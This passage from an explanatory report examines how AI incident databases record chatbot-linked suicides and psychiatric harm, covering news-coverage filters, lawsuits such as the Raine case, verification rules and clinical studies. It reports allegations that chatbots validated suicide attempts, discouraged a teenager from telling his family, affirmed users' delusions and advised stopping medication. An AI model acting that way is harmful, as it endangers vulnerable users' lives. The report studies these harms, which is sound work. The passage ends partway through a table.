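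The answer could depend heavily on who fills in the form. For Adam Raine's death, his parents might choose "direct cause" and "failure to act", while OpenAI might choose "overreliance and intentional misuse", even if they agreed on every other field. The form does record the submitter's relation to the incident, so a reader could see why the answers differed.

Separate codes for the same three cases might look like this:

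| Question | Raine | The man in hospital | The dependent woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened to the person? | Death by suicide | Psychotic episode and hospital admission | Loss of friendships |
| What did the chatbot do? | Allegedly validated his attempts and discouraged him from telling his family | Agreed that his neighbours were spying on him | Provided company for six hours a night |
| How strong is the connection? | His parents allege one and OpenAI denies responsibility | Unclear, since the delusion may have come first | Unclear, since loneliness may have led her to the chatbot |

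An editor could then correct one answer without changing the others. If medical records showed that the man had suspected his neighbours for a year before he first used the chatbot, the connection would look weaker, but it would still be true that he was in hospital and that the chatbot had agreed with him.

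## What news coverage lets in and leaves out

AIID and AIM both depend on the news, so a mental-health breakdown that no journalist has heard of will rarely reach either database, however serious it was. The OECD chose media reports as AIM's starting point because many other incidents never become public.

### Six filters between a harm and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a funnel with six filters. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

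| Filter | What has to happen | How a case can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and someone can detect it | A man hides his delusions from everyone he knows |
| Attribution | Someone recognises the AI system's part in it | A family blames a lost job and never learns about the chatbot |
| Recording | A record exists and survives | The user deletes the conversations |
| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches someone who reports it | The family keeps the conversations private |
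| Capture | The database picks up the report | AIM's news supplier doesn't tag the story as being about AI |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | The story describes dependence but no specific event |

Losses compound with each filter. Suppose one kind of case has a 90 per cent chance of passing each filter and another kind has a 60 per cent chance. After six filters, about 53 per cent of the first kind would reach the database but fewer than 5 per cent of the second, roughly an elevenfold difference.

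Mengesha and colleagues expect news outlets to report sudden, dramatic harms most often, especially when AI's role is obvious and the victims speak English, have money and are willing to talk. They expect slow harms that are hard to attribute to AI to be reported least. A teenager's suicide after months of saved conversations has most of the features that make coverage likely, while the case of the hypothetical woman who spends six hours a night with a companion chatbot has almost none.

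### How Sophie Rottenberg's case came to light

Sophie Rottenberg's death narrowly passed all six filters. She was 29, had left a job as a public health policy analyst in Washington, and had moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York. She died by suicide in early February 2025. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, neither her parents nor her best friend knew how distressed she was, and her therapist didn't know that she was suicidal. She had been confiding in ChatGPT about both, using a prompt shared on Reddit to make it act as a therapist called Harry.

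Her family was unusually well placed to notice. Her father, a psychologist at Cornell University who studies depression, had helped her find the therapist. Her mother, Laura Reiley, saw her on her phone in the mornings but didn't realise she was spending hours with a chatbot.

Months after Rottenberg's death, her best friend visited Ithaca, asked to see her laptop and happened to find her conversations with ChatGPT, which run to nearly 1,800 pages. The record already existed, so here the third filter came before the second. If Rottenberg had deleted the conversations, or if her friend hadn't asked for the laptop, her parents would probably have had no reason to connect her death with ChatGPT.

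Her parents then decided not to sue, so there was no court complaint for reporters to find. But Reiley is a journalist, and she wrote about the conversations in the New York Times that August, about six months after her daughter died. Parents in another profession might have told the story only to friends, or in a post that few people read, and it probably wouldn't have reached either database.

The case was also less clear-cut than some others. In one reply, ChatGPT advised Rottenberg to see a therapist and gave her the number of the 988 crisis line, though it isn't clear whether she contacted it. One of Reiley's complaints is that her daughter could tell the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts, so the people around her never heard them. AIID can record this as an allegation, but a database that required evidence of a reply encouraging suicide might have left the case out.

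The scope filter can be too loose as well as too strict. The AIM entry *AI Chatbots Linked to Mental Health Harms and Fatal Incidents in Therapy* (OECD, 2025) seems to rest on a general article about chatbots used for therapy. AIM's software classified it as an incident because the article described actual harms as well as experts' concerns. Because a general article like this is already news, it can enter AIM more easily than one person's breakdown that nobody has written about.

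### What 71 news articles reported

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Hudon et al., 2026) is the most detailed study of this coverage. The researchers, based in Montreal, searched Google News for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI companion" together with words such as "psychosis", "suicide" and "hospitalization". They screened the first 100 results of each search and kept articles in English or French that described a specific case and came from a recognised news outlet. Of 214 articles, 71 qualified, covering 36 cases. Two people coded each article independently and settled their differences by discussion.

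The search went back to November 2022, but every qualifying article appeared between 16 September 2025 and 19 January 2026. Google News probably ranked recent stories highest, and the researchers stopped at 100 results. The study therefore misses Reiley's essay and the first reports of the Raine lawsuit, both from August 2025. It covers about four months, during which several lawsuits were in the news.

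The search terms also affected which chatbots appeared. The searches named only ChatGPT, which featured in 51 of the 71 articles, and Character.AI, which featured in 10. For their review, the psychiatrist Allen Frances and the student Luciana Ramos searched academic databases as well as news, using broader terms such as "chatbot adverse events". Al-Sibai reports in *Harm Induction* that they found a wide range of mental-health problems linked to more than two dozen chatbots.

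Hudon's most prominent result is that suicides made up 35 of the 61 outcomes (57 per cent). The abstract describes the 61 as cases, but the study has only 36 cases, so the 61 must be articles. The difference matters because newspapers cover some deaths many times. If one suicide produced ten articles and nine hospital admissions produced one each, suicides would make up 53 per cent of the articles but only 10 per cent of the cases.

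The study also recorded how each article described the connection between the chatbot and the harm, and what evidence it relied on:

| Main evidence | Articles | "Alleged" | "Contributed to" | "Caused" | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs or screenshots | 34 | 23 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Family testimony | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Lawsuit or complaint | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiple sources | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
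| Police or medical report | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Other or unknown | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Hudon and his co-authors predicted that many articles would use stronger causal language than their evidence supported, but more than half used "alleged" and only five used "caused". None of those five relied mainly on a lawsuit, perhaps because reporters tend to copy the cautious wording of court coverage. Most categories contain too few articles to support further conclusions.

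Only one of the 71 articles relied mainly on a police or medical report. Such records may exist for the other cases, but hospitals and coroners rarely give them to reporters. A chat log shows what the user and the chatbot wrote, but it can't establish a diagnosis or show how ill the user was beforehand. In 38 articles, the person's psychiatric history was unknown or unreported. Only four articles mentioned another possible explanation for what happened.

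This leaves AIID's editors without some of the information they need to judge whether the harm would have happened but for the chatbot. An article that omits a previous psychotic episode or a recent divorce makes the chatbot's role look larger than it may have been. The editors can attach more sources, but articles based on the same chat log will usually omit the same facts.

### Why lawsuits supply so many cases

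At least 42 of the 71 articles mentioned a lawsuit. The researchers give the share as 93 per cent, which excludes 26 articles for which they recorded nothing about legal action. If none of those mentioned a lawsuit, the share would be 59 per cent.

A legal complaint gives reporters much of the material they would otherwise have to gather. Hudon and his co-authors point out that litigation provides a structured story, identifiable people and documents such as chat transcripts. The Raine complaint, for example, named the parents and the company, quoted the conversations and gave the month when Adam began using ChatGPT. A reporter could write a detailed story on the day of filing without finding the family or persuading them to share Adam's messages.

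A lawsuit gets a case through three of the six filters at once, because the family has already attributed the harm to a chatbot, the lawyers have preserved the record, and the filing makes it public. It also makes capture more likely, because coverage of a suit against OpenAI is clearly about AI, whereas a local report of a young man's death may not mention a chatbot.

Lawyers also choose which cases to take. They are likely to prefer a serious harm, a long and well-preserved chat log, and a client whose history the company can't easily blame. A teenager's death often fits this description better than an adult's relapse into psychosis. Still, three of the seven suits filed on 6 November 2025 concerned people who had survived, and those suits brought their breakdowns into the news along with the four deaths.

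American families can sue more easily because the best-known chatbot companies are based in the United States, and injury lawyers there often take a share of any award instead of charging fees in advance. A family in Poland or Kenya would need to find a lawyer willing to sue a foreign company. Kristie Carrier's suit over her daughter's death in Canada shows that people abroad can bring such cases, but 51 of the 71 articles concerned cases in the United States.

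Complaints also give only one side. Of the 60 articles for which the researchers coded a company response, 27 mentioned safety updates and only four mentioned that the company denied or disputed the claims. A settlement can also stop the supply of documents, because it usually ends a case before witnesses testify or a court rules on what happened. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits over harm to teenagers, according to a CNN report that Mengesha and colleagues cite.

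### Cases that seldom become news

Little is known about cases outside the English-speaking world. Hudon's study included only articles in English and French. Five came from French outlets, but the study recorded no cases in France, so the French press was probably covering deaths abroad. AIM handles many more languages, but its foreign-language articles can also be about American cases. Most of the articles in its first Raine entry are Spanish-language reports about a boy in California.

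*Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2026) analysed 3,494 AIM incidents of all kinds up to October 2024 and found that 48 per cent occurred in the United States. Some of this imbalance may reflect a real difference in where incidents happen, since Americans adopted chatbots early and in large numbers. But the OECD describes AIM's sources as "reputable international news outlets", which suggests that a small regional newspaper might not qualify.

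Adults without close relatives are probably missing too. Adam Raine, Zane Shamblin, Austin Gordon and Sophie Rottenberg each had a parent who made the case public. A man who lived alone and had lost touch with his family might leave just as long a chat log, but someone would have to unlock his phone, read the conversations and tell a journalist. Some people turn to chatbots because they are lonely, so the heaviest users may be among the least likely to have anyone who could do this. Only one of the 71 articles was about a person aged 65 or over.

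The coverage also includes far more articles about men and boys (51) than about women and girls (eight). Part of the gap may come from the focus on suicide, because more men than women die by suicide in most countries. Repeated coverage of a few male victims would also widen it. The gap is not evidence that chatbots are more dangerous for men.

The largest gap in news coverage is non-fatal breakdowns. In the general population, suicide attempts far outnumber deaths by suicide, but Hudon's study has 35 articles about suicides and two about attempts. Another 12 were about psychiatric hospital admissions, and one was about an admission followed by suicide. If chatbot-linked cases follow the general pattern even roughly, news coverage reverses the true ratio of attempts to deaths.

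The imbalance is even greater for minors. Nineteen of the 21 articles about someone under 18 reported a death, compared with 17 of the 35 about adults aged 18 to 64. Parents whose child survives have good reason to avoid publicity, since the child still has to go back to school. Families may therefore keep non-fatal crises private, so these articles could make chatbot-linked crises in teenagers seem nearly always fatal.

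Survivors can tell their own stories, but many have reasons not to. People who have recovered from a delusion may fear for their jobs if they describe it publicly, and those who are still deluded won't blame the chatbot because they believe it told them the truth. The Human Line Project's collection of almost 450 accounts suggests that many more people will speak when they don't have to go through a newspaper or a court, although nobody has independently confirmed most of what they describe.

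Emotional dependence that doesn't lead to a crisis is harder to find by any of these routes. Mengesha and colleagues argue that some harms are too diffuse, private or personal to measure through individual reports, and they include their case study of chatbots and self-harm among these. To measure such harms, they recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems.

### How attention moves between themes

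News coverage also changes over time. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) traced this in AIID's reports for *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, a piece of university coursework. Coverage of robot accidents was prominent from 2015 to 2018 and then declined sharply, while self-driving cars stayed in the news throughout. In 2023, much of the coverage shifted to ChatGPT and other generative systems. AIID also received fewer reports in 2022, which the students attribute to a data collection problem rather than a fall in incidents.

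AIM shows a similar change. *Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents* found an average of 12.0 incidents a month before ChatGPT's release and 95.9 afterwards. The paper calls this a 4.6-fold increase, but 95.9 is about eight times 12.0. The language of the entries shifted from facial recognition and autonomous vehicles towards chatbots. Entries about child safety were much more negative in tone (−0.326) than those about autonomous vehicles (−0.077), on a scale where −1 is the most negative.

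The number of recorded incidents has kept growing. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports figures from Stanford's annual AI Index. AIM reached 435 incidents a month at the start of 2026 and had recently averaged more than 300, while AIID recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. These figures cover every kind of AI harm, from deepfakes to car crashes. The OECD notes on AIM's front page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

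The OECD's February 2026 paper on trends in media-reported incidents measures how media coverage is divided among its 14 themes. It finds that some themes take a growing share of the coverage, some take a shrinking share, and others come and go. A theme's share can shrink even while its number of reports grows. If child safety went from 10 reports out of 100 to 20 out of 400, its reports would double but its share would halve.

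Coverage can also change which cases people find. After reading about a death linked to ChatGPT, another family might search an old laptop and discover conversations from a year earlier. That case would pass the attribution filter only because of the first story. Some deaths added to the databases after August 2025 may have been discovered this way, so a cluster of new entries could reflect when cases were discovered rather than when the deaths occurred.

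### Why official reporting doesn't fill the gap

A compulsory register would not depend on journalists or lawyers, but no existing law creates one for chatbot-linked breakdowns. Mengesha and colleagues reviewed reporting duties as of May 2026 and found only three laws that require reports specifically about AI incidents, one in the EU and two in American states. California has also passed a narrower law on companion chatbots, SB 243.

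| Law | Who reports | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, to the EU AI Office |
| California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control |
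| New York's RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Much the same as SB 53 |
| California's SB 243, signed in October 2025 | Operators of companion chatbots | The number of times they referred users to crisis services, yearly from July 2027 |

The EU law comes closest to covering an individual death. A company such as OpenAI would more likely report under Article 55 than Article 73, because people confiding in a general chatbot does not by itself make it "high-risk". But the law doesn't require the authorities to combine or publish the reports, so they might never reach AIID or AIM. Mengesha and colleagues also criticise the definition of a serious incident for leaving out many harms that most people would consider serious.

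SB 53 and the RAISE Act are aimed at catastrophic-scale harms, which do not include one person's suicide. Neither law requires incident reports to be public.

SB 243 is the only one of these laws that requires companies to report specifically on suicidal users, and California's Office of Suicide Prevention must publish the figures. The figures will be totals because the law bars companies from including information that identifies users. If such a law had covered Sophie Rottenberg's conversations, ChatGPT's advice to call 988 might have added one to the year's referrals, but the total would not have shown whether she lived or died.

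Any duty on companies also depends on what they know. OpenAI could see that a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, but it had no direct way of learning that she had died. Her parents and friend knew about the death but not the conversations. Probably nobody knew about both until the friend opened the laptop.

Doctors might be able to connect a patient's chatbot use to mental-health harm, especially if the patient survives. They can report a suspected side effect of a medicine to a national register without proving that the drug caused it, but chatbots mostly fall outside such systems. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved any AI chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental disorder as of May 2026, and people use general-purpose chatbots without a prescription or a doctor's knowledge. A psychiatrist who suspects that ChatGPT worsened a patient's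 psychosis can write up the case for a journal, but has no obvious official register to send it to.

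## What is verified, and by whom

AIID and AIM both publish claims that a chatbot contributed to someone's death, and neither investigates whether the claims are true. AIID's editors check that an entry agrees with its sources, while the OECD warns readers that it doesn't verify the news articles AIM uses. Better evidence about causes has to come from courts or clinical research, and so far there is little of it.

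### What each database promises

Atherton and McGregor ask AIID's editors to reread a finished title and description against the baseline report. Editors also confirm the date and make sure the source reports AI's involvement as a fact, not a suspicion. These checks catch an editor's mistakes but not a source's. If a newspaper misquotes a chat log, an entry that repeats the misquotation will pass.

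Editors weigh their sources to some extent. Under the guide, they should consider whether a source is independent, how close it was to the event, and whether it comes from someone with a stake in the case, such as the developer or the harmed person. A company's statement, for example, can be good evidence of what the company did but self-protective about who was responsible. They should also look for contrary reporting. Even so, Atherton and McGregor describe an incident title as a summary of claims that the sources support, not a finding of legal liability or technical causation.

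The OECD promises less, stating on its methodology page that it "does not independently verify the accuracy, completeness, or validity" of third-party information and that AIM may contain errors and omissions. The page also attributes any opinions on AIM to the outlets that published them. That is fair for the articles, but a language model writes the explanation of why an event counts as an incident, and no outlet has approved that text. The OECD's April 2026 entry on Adam Raine also carries a notice that the entry's contents don't represent the organisation's official views. Neither a news outlet nor the OECD therefore endorses the entry's statement that ChatGPT's use led to his death.

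### Allegations, admissions and findings

AIID's guide matches the wording of a title to the kind of evidence behind it. The last column applies each rule to the Raine case, and all its entries after the first row are hypothetical.

| What the sources contain | AIID's wording | Effect on the Raine entry |
|---|---|---|
| An allegation or a pending lawsuit | "Allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly" | The present wording |
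| A company's admission of the event, but not of wrongdoing | State the admitted event directly, but stay cautious about disputed causes or harm | If OpenAI accepted that the chat logs were genuine, editors could describe the conversations as fact |
| A settlement without an admission | Keep describing the wrongdoing as alleged | A payment to the parents would change nothing |
| A violation found by a court or regulator | State the finding directly and name the body if useful | Editors could report a judgment against OpenAI as fact |

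The settlement rule matters most for chatbot cases, because entries on the settled Character.AI lawsuits could keep the word "allegedly" permanently. The wording rules don't cover a suit that a judge dismisses or a company wins, and they don't mention coroners.

The AI Incident Database's description of Adam Raine's death uses "reportedly" or "allegedly" six times in three sentences. It even applies "reportedly" to his parents' lawsuit, although anyone can confirm the filing from court records. It uses the same adverbs for the claims that ChatGPT validated his suicide attempts and discouraged him from telling his family, so readers can't tell from the wording which statements are disputed. The description would be more informative if editors hedged only the disputed statements.

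AIM's April entry has the opposite problem:

| Subject | AIID, Incident 1192 | AIM, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's replies | Transcripts "reportedly show" empathetic support, but "allegedly" also harmful replies | ChatGPT provided information and encouragement related to self-harm |
| Safeguards | The parents allege that they failed | They failed, through a "malfunction or design failure" |
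| Link to the death | He allegedly received guidance "before" he died | ChatGPT's use "directly led to severe harm" |
| Supportive replies | Mentioned | Not mentioned |

The AIM text is also inconsistent. It first describes ChatGPT's use as having directly led to the death, then describes a malfunction or design failure as a "direct contributing factor", which allows for other causes. In the summary, ChatGPT's fault is failing to trigger its safety protocols, but in the explanation it is overriding them. A malfunction also differs from a design failure, since a badly designed product can work exactly as its maker intended. The generated text uses these descriptions interchangeably, though the differences could matter a great deal in court.

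One part of the AIID page is unhedged, the labels that software assigned to the case under the MIT scheme. They list "AI" as the responsible entity and "Unintentional" as the intent. The page defines the responsible entity as the one "presented as" the main cause, so that label describes how the sources present the case. A researcher who downloads only the labels could easily mistake it for a finding about the cause.

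### Corrections and withdrawals

Atherton and McGregor tell editors to correct errors openly and explain any change in what an incident covers. If later reporting undermines a central claim, editors should revise the entry or stop adding to it. If the evidence no longer supports AI's involvement, they may have to reclassify or remove the entry. Each incident page links to a history of its edits.

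The clearest reason to withdraw an entry about a suicide would be proof that the chat logs were forged. A court victory for the company probably wouldn't be enough, because an AIID entry doesn't depend on legal responsibility. A jury could accept that a chatbot made harmful replies but still find that the company wasn't liable. Editors would more likely attach the verdict as a report and add a note.

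The known correction to the Raine entry removed ChatGPT and GPT-4o from the list of companies and didn't change any claim about the death. Neither AIID's guide nor the methodology page for the OECD's AIM lists withdrawn entries. Researchers could find entries withdrawn from AIID by comparing database exports from different dates. That would be much harder for AIM, which has no bulk download. AIM's methodology page also doesn't describe a procedure for correcting an entry.

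### The two sides in the Raine lawsuit

A court could eventually make the finding that both databases lack. Adam's parents are suing for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Under strict liability, they would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless, but they would still have to show that a defect in ChatGPT contributed to his death.

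Much of their case is about how OpenAI designed the product. They allege that the company already had technology to block users who asked for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. They also claim that design choices made Adam dependent on ChatGPT, and their amended complaint adds that OpenAI loosened its rules on discussing suicide in the year before he died. If they can prove this, the death would look more like a foreseeable consequence of the company's decisions than the result of a few bad replies.

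On the day the parents sued, OpenAI published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including how ChatGPT blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services. It later argued in its defence that Adam had misused the product and that ChatGPT had repeatedly encouraged him to seek help.

Both accounts of the conversations may be accurate, since months of messages can include many suggestions to seek help as well as replies that made things worse. It is harder to judge whether the safe replies excuse the others, and whether "misuse" fairly describes what a suicidal 16-year-old typed into a chatbot.

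On 30 January 2026, Judge Stephen M. Murphy ordered the case coordinated with other California lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT harmed users' mental health. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 suits, including Raine's and one over the Connecticut murder-suicide, and reports that one of the plaintiffs' lawyers objected. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 and adds that Murphy paused them until a trial judge took over.

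The suits share questions of law and fact, according to *Case Update* by the Tech Justice Law Project, one of the organisations representing the Raines. One judge can now handle those questions before trial, but the cause of each person's death or illness will still need separate evidence.

In the latest reported step, in August 2026, Judge Ethan P. Schulman approved a leadership team of four co-lead lawyers, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death, so that claim is still an allegation.

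### Would he have died anyway?

Under AIID's but-for test, an editor judges whether the harm would probably have happened "in substantially the same way" without the system. For a suicide, the answer depends partly on how the editor interprets that phrase. If Adam Raine would have died a year later in different circumstances without the chatbot, an editor could reasonably treat that as a different harm. On that reading, the test is easier to meet, because the chatbot only has to have changed how or when the death happened.

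The answer also depends on what the editor imagines in the chatbot's place. Without ChatGPT, Adam might have confided in a friend, searched the web or told nobody. If ChatGPT had ended the conversation and urged him to tell his parents, the outcome might have been different again. The guide's question also covers a system's omissions. This suggests that editors may compare what the chatbot did with what a safer one would have done, but the guide doesn't say so.

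Adam's reported earlier suicide attempts suggest that he was already in serious danger. But if ChatGPT discouraged him from telling his family, who might have stepped in, he would probably have been less isolated without it, though it is much less certain that he would have lived.

Sophie Rottenberg's case is harder because ChatGPT did direct her towards help. The but-for question is then whether she would have told someone if she had not used ChatGPT. She hid her suicidal thoughts even from her therapist, so she might have hidden them from everyone.

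The word "probably" creates a different problem. Suppose that 1,000 suicidal people use a chatbot and 15 of them die within a year, but only 10 would have died without it. If the chatbot saved nobody, it caused five deaths. But the chance that it made the difference for any one of the 15 is only one in three. More generally:

chance that the chatbot made the difference = (R − 1) / R

Here *R* is the risk of death with the chatbot divided by the risk without it. In the example, *R* is 15/10, or 1.5. The chance exceeds one half only when the chatbot more than doubles the risk. An editor who knew these figures but nothing else about the 15 people would have to conclude that each would probably have died anyway. The test would exclude all 15 cases, including the five deaths the chatbot caused.

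Nobody knows *R* for any real chatbot. AIID's editors apply the test to what the sources allege, and Incident 1192 passes because the parents say ChatGPT played a decisive role. The test is useful for excluding stories in which a chatbot was merely present, such as a report that someone who died had used ChatGPT for homework, but it doesn't measure how many of the deaths in AIID would have happened anyway.

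### What chat logs, medical records and coroners can show

A complete chat log is the best evidence of what a chatbot wrote and when. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died by suicide in April 2026, have used his conversations to reconstruct his last months. They say he first asked ChatGPT about Stoicism in January, then asked it directly about ending his life on 30 March, 23 days before he died (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). The log can't show what else happened in those 23 days, or how strongly the replies affected him. It may also lack deleted messages and conversations with other chatbots, and the public usually sees only excerpts one side has chosen.

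Medical history helps show whether an illness came before the chatbot. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, warns in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026) that media reports may omit a family history of schizophrenia or delusions. He adds that people whose symptoms seem to start with a chatbot often stay up all night and withdraw from others, and that these habits can push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis.

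If a man stays awake for four nights because he can't stop talking to a chatbot, however, lost sleep may be how the chatbot made him ill rather than a separate explanation. A medical record could show the lack of sleep, and the timestamps in the chat log could show what kept him awake.

Habib's family reports that a police investigation found no history of mental illness. Such a finding is limited evidence that a person was well, because he may have had symptoms he never told a doctor about.

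A coroner or medical examiner can establish the medical cause of a death and often whether the person intended to die, but seldom why. Even a detailed finding may not show whether a chatbot played a role. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026) describes a lawsuit over the death, not by suicide, of Bowen Wan, a Seattle engineer with epilepsy. Her parents allege that ChatGPT coached her to stop taking her medication. According to their complaint, the medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy and found a low level of the drug in her body. These findings fit the parents' account but don't establish that OpenAI was responsible.

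In Wan's case, investigators can trace a physical sequence from the chatbot's alleged advice to the drug level to the death. No laboratory test can connect a conversation to a suicide in the same way.

Investigators sometimes comment on a chatbot's role. Habib's family says the police identified long philosophical discussions with AI as a contributing factor in his death. If the police report confirms this, it would be stronger evidence than most cases have. For now, the public account of the finding comes from his family, who are suing OpenAI, and calling the discussions a contributing factor doesn't necessarily mean he would have lived without them.

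### Reports sent to the Human Line Project

Three outside reviews have looked at groups of cases. The largest, *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), analysed accounts that people sent to the Human Line Project, the Canadian support group, through its online form from August 2025 to February 2026. The researchers, most of them at King's College London, removed duplicates, empty forms and accounts with too little detail from the original 237 responses. That left 185 responses, 95 from chatbot users themselves and 90 from other people, mostly relatives and partners.

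Clinicians working in pairs read each account and coded what it described, and a third person settled their disagreements. They didn't interview anyone or see medical records. The Human Line Project had removed names and contact details before sharing the accounts, so the researchers couldn't have followed up on them.

The raters found descriptions of delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts, and in 50 of those 102 the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. Grandiose delusions (58) were more common than persecutory ones (35). The most common theme was a belief that AI was conscious, which appeared in 47 of the 102. This may be partly because the form for relatives and friends included a question about whether the person had described the AI as conscious or alive.

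Common consequences included social isolation (57 per cent), relationship breakdown (33 per cent) and job loss (17 per cent). Four accounts, or about 2 per cent, described a death by suicide, whereas suicides made up more than half of the outcomes in Hudon's study of news coverage. The project's form therefore collects many non-fatal cases that newspapers leave out.

The clinicians agreed more on some questions than on others. The table gives Cohen's kappa for six of them, with 1 as perfect agreement:

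| What the raters had to decide | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Did the person die by suicide? | 1.00 |
| Was the person admitted to hospital? | 0.74 |
| Did the person have delusions? | 0.52 |
| Did the chatbot validate the person's beliefs? | 0.52 |
| Did the chatbot encourage harm? | 0.44 |
| Was this the first sign of a new mental illness? | 0.35 |

The raters agreed most on plain events and least on the judgements that matter most for deciding what part a chatbot played. The perfect agreement score for suicide means that both raters understood the accounts in the same way, but it doesn't show that anyone checked the deaths against official records.

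The low score for new illness affects the study's finding that 45 per cent of the accounts suggested a first mental illness. Information about earlier illness was also uneven. Among people writing about themselves, 55 per cent reported a previous psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 9 per cent in the accounts by others. The second figure is almost certainly too low, because the form for relatives and friends did not ask about earlier diagnoses.

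Some of the researchers have relevant interests. Etienne Brisson, who runs the Human Line Project, is a co-author, although the King's researchers did the coding independently. Two of the King's researchers receive OpenAI funding for other work. Morrin and colleagues describe the results as preliminary signs of a safety problem, not evidence of causation.

### Medical records at Vanderbilt

The study with the best access to medical evidence appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry* on 7 October 2026. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee had noticed more patients with delusions about AI, so they searched the centre's records. According to *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026), the search covered 215,712 people who received mental-health care there between December 2022 and April 2026.

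The researchers selected 187 episodes from the records of 73 patients, as the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026) reports. They sorted the patients into three groups:

- **AI psychosis (28 patients):** The researchers linked the psychosis to chatbot use.
- **AI-related delusions (28 patients):** The patient's delusions involved AI, but there was no evidence that the patient had used it.
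- **Neutral use (17 patients):** The patient had used AI for something unrelated, such as finding recipes.

The separate group for AI-related delusions is a strength because a man who believes that an AI controls his thoughts might never have used a chatbot, and a news story about him could easily leave out that fact.

For the 28 patients with AI psychosis, the researchers also classified the chatbot's role. They used four categories that Torous and two co-authors had proposed in The Lancet:

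| Role | What the chatbot did | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | Reinforced symptoms that the patient already had | 18 |
| Object | Became the subject of the delusion | 6 |
| Catalyst | Set off new symptoms | 3 |
| Co-author | Helped to build the delusional story | 1 |

Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, but the researchers classified the chatbot as the catalyst in only three cases, so they assigned it a different role in at least 14 of the first episodes. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis may turn to AI to make sense of their experiences, and that this could make the illness worse.

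In the results from King's, 45 per cent of accounts suggested a first illness. An illness can be new without the chatbot having started it, so this figure does not measure how often a chatbot was the catalyst.

In 24 of the 28 cases, the patient came to the centre after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers link this to the model's documented tendency to agree with users. But about 57 per cent of the study period came after the release, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases in that period. The other eight could reflect the model's behaviour, the general growth in chatbot use or doctors' greater awareness of the problem.

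The study's stated limits are that it covers one medical centre and that nobody has clinically validated its rating system. Records also omit whatever patients don't mention. A similar Danish study found 38 psychiatric patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* points out that doctors there didn't routinely ask about chatbots, and that the patients might have become worse anyway. Such studies omit people who never sought treatment, who may include some of those who died.

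Kommersant's *Бот простит* (2026) describes all 73 patients in the Vanderbilt study as having been hospitalized after talking to AI, although 28 had no known chatbot use and 17 had used chatbots for unrelated things. AIM takes its information from news articles, so it could repeat this kind of mistake without anyone checking the original study.

### Kookmin Ilbo's review of legal complaints

In February 2026, Kim, Kim and colleagues, reporters at the South Korean newspaper Kookmin Ilbo, published a review of 22 cases from around the world since 2023. Twelve were suicides, and the other ten included killings, suicide attempts and self-harm. The reporters obtained the complaints in all 16 cases that had led to lawsuits, read the conversations described in them, and interviewed about 20 people, including relatives, lawyers and foreign journalists.

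Researchers found that chatbots tended to agree with users even when those users expressed suicidal plans or delusions. They also noticed that people who confided in a chatbot often stopped confiding in anyone else, which hid the danger from their families. Sophie Rottenberg's mother made a similar complaint.

Reading the complaints made the review more reliable than one based on other newspapers' summaries. But a pattern shared by sixteen complaints could reflect how these chatbots behave or which cases and messages lawyers select. According to the reporters, the companies argue that existing depression, family relationships and other factors make causation hard to establish. Testing that argument would require medical records and complete chat logs from each case.

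The reporters interpret Character.AI's settlement of six lawsuits as a partial acceptance of responsibility. AIID's rules don't allow that inference, and its approach is safer. A company might settle because it expects to lose, but it might also want to avoid legal costs or publicity, and the terms of these settlements are confidential.

The review also reports that no South Korean suicide had an officially confirmed link to chatbot use. Kim and colleagues suggest that investigators may not have found the conversations yet. That is plausible and a reason to examine phones and laptops more carefully, but it isn't evidence that such cases exist.

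### Which evidence each tracker uses

Public trackers rely mainly on the kinds of evidence that are easiest to obtain. The clinical studies and Kookmin Ilbo's review are included for comparison.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
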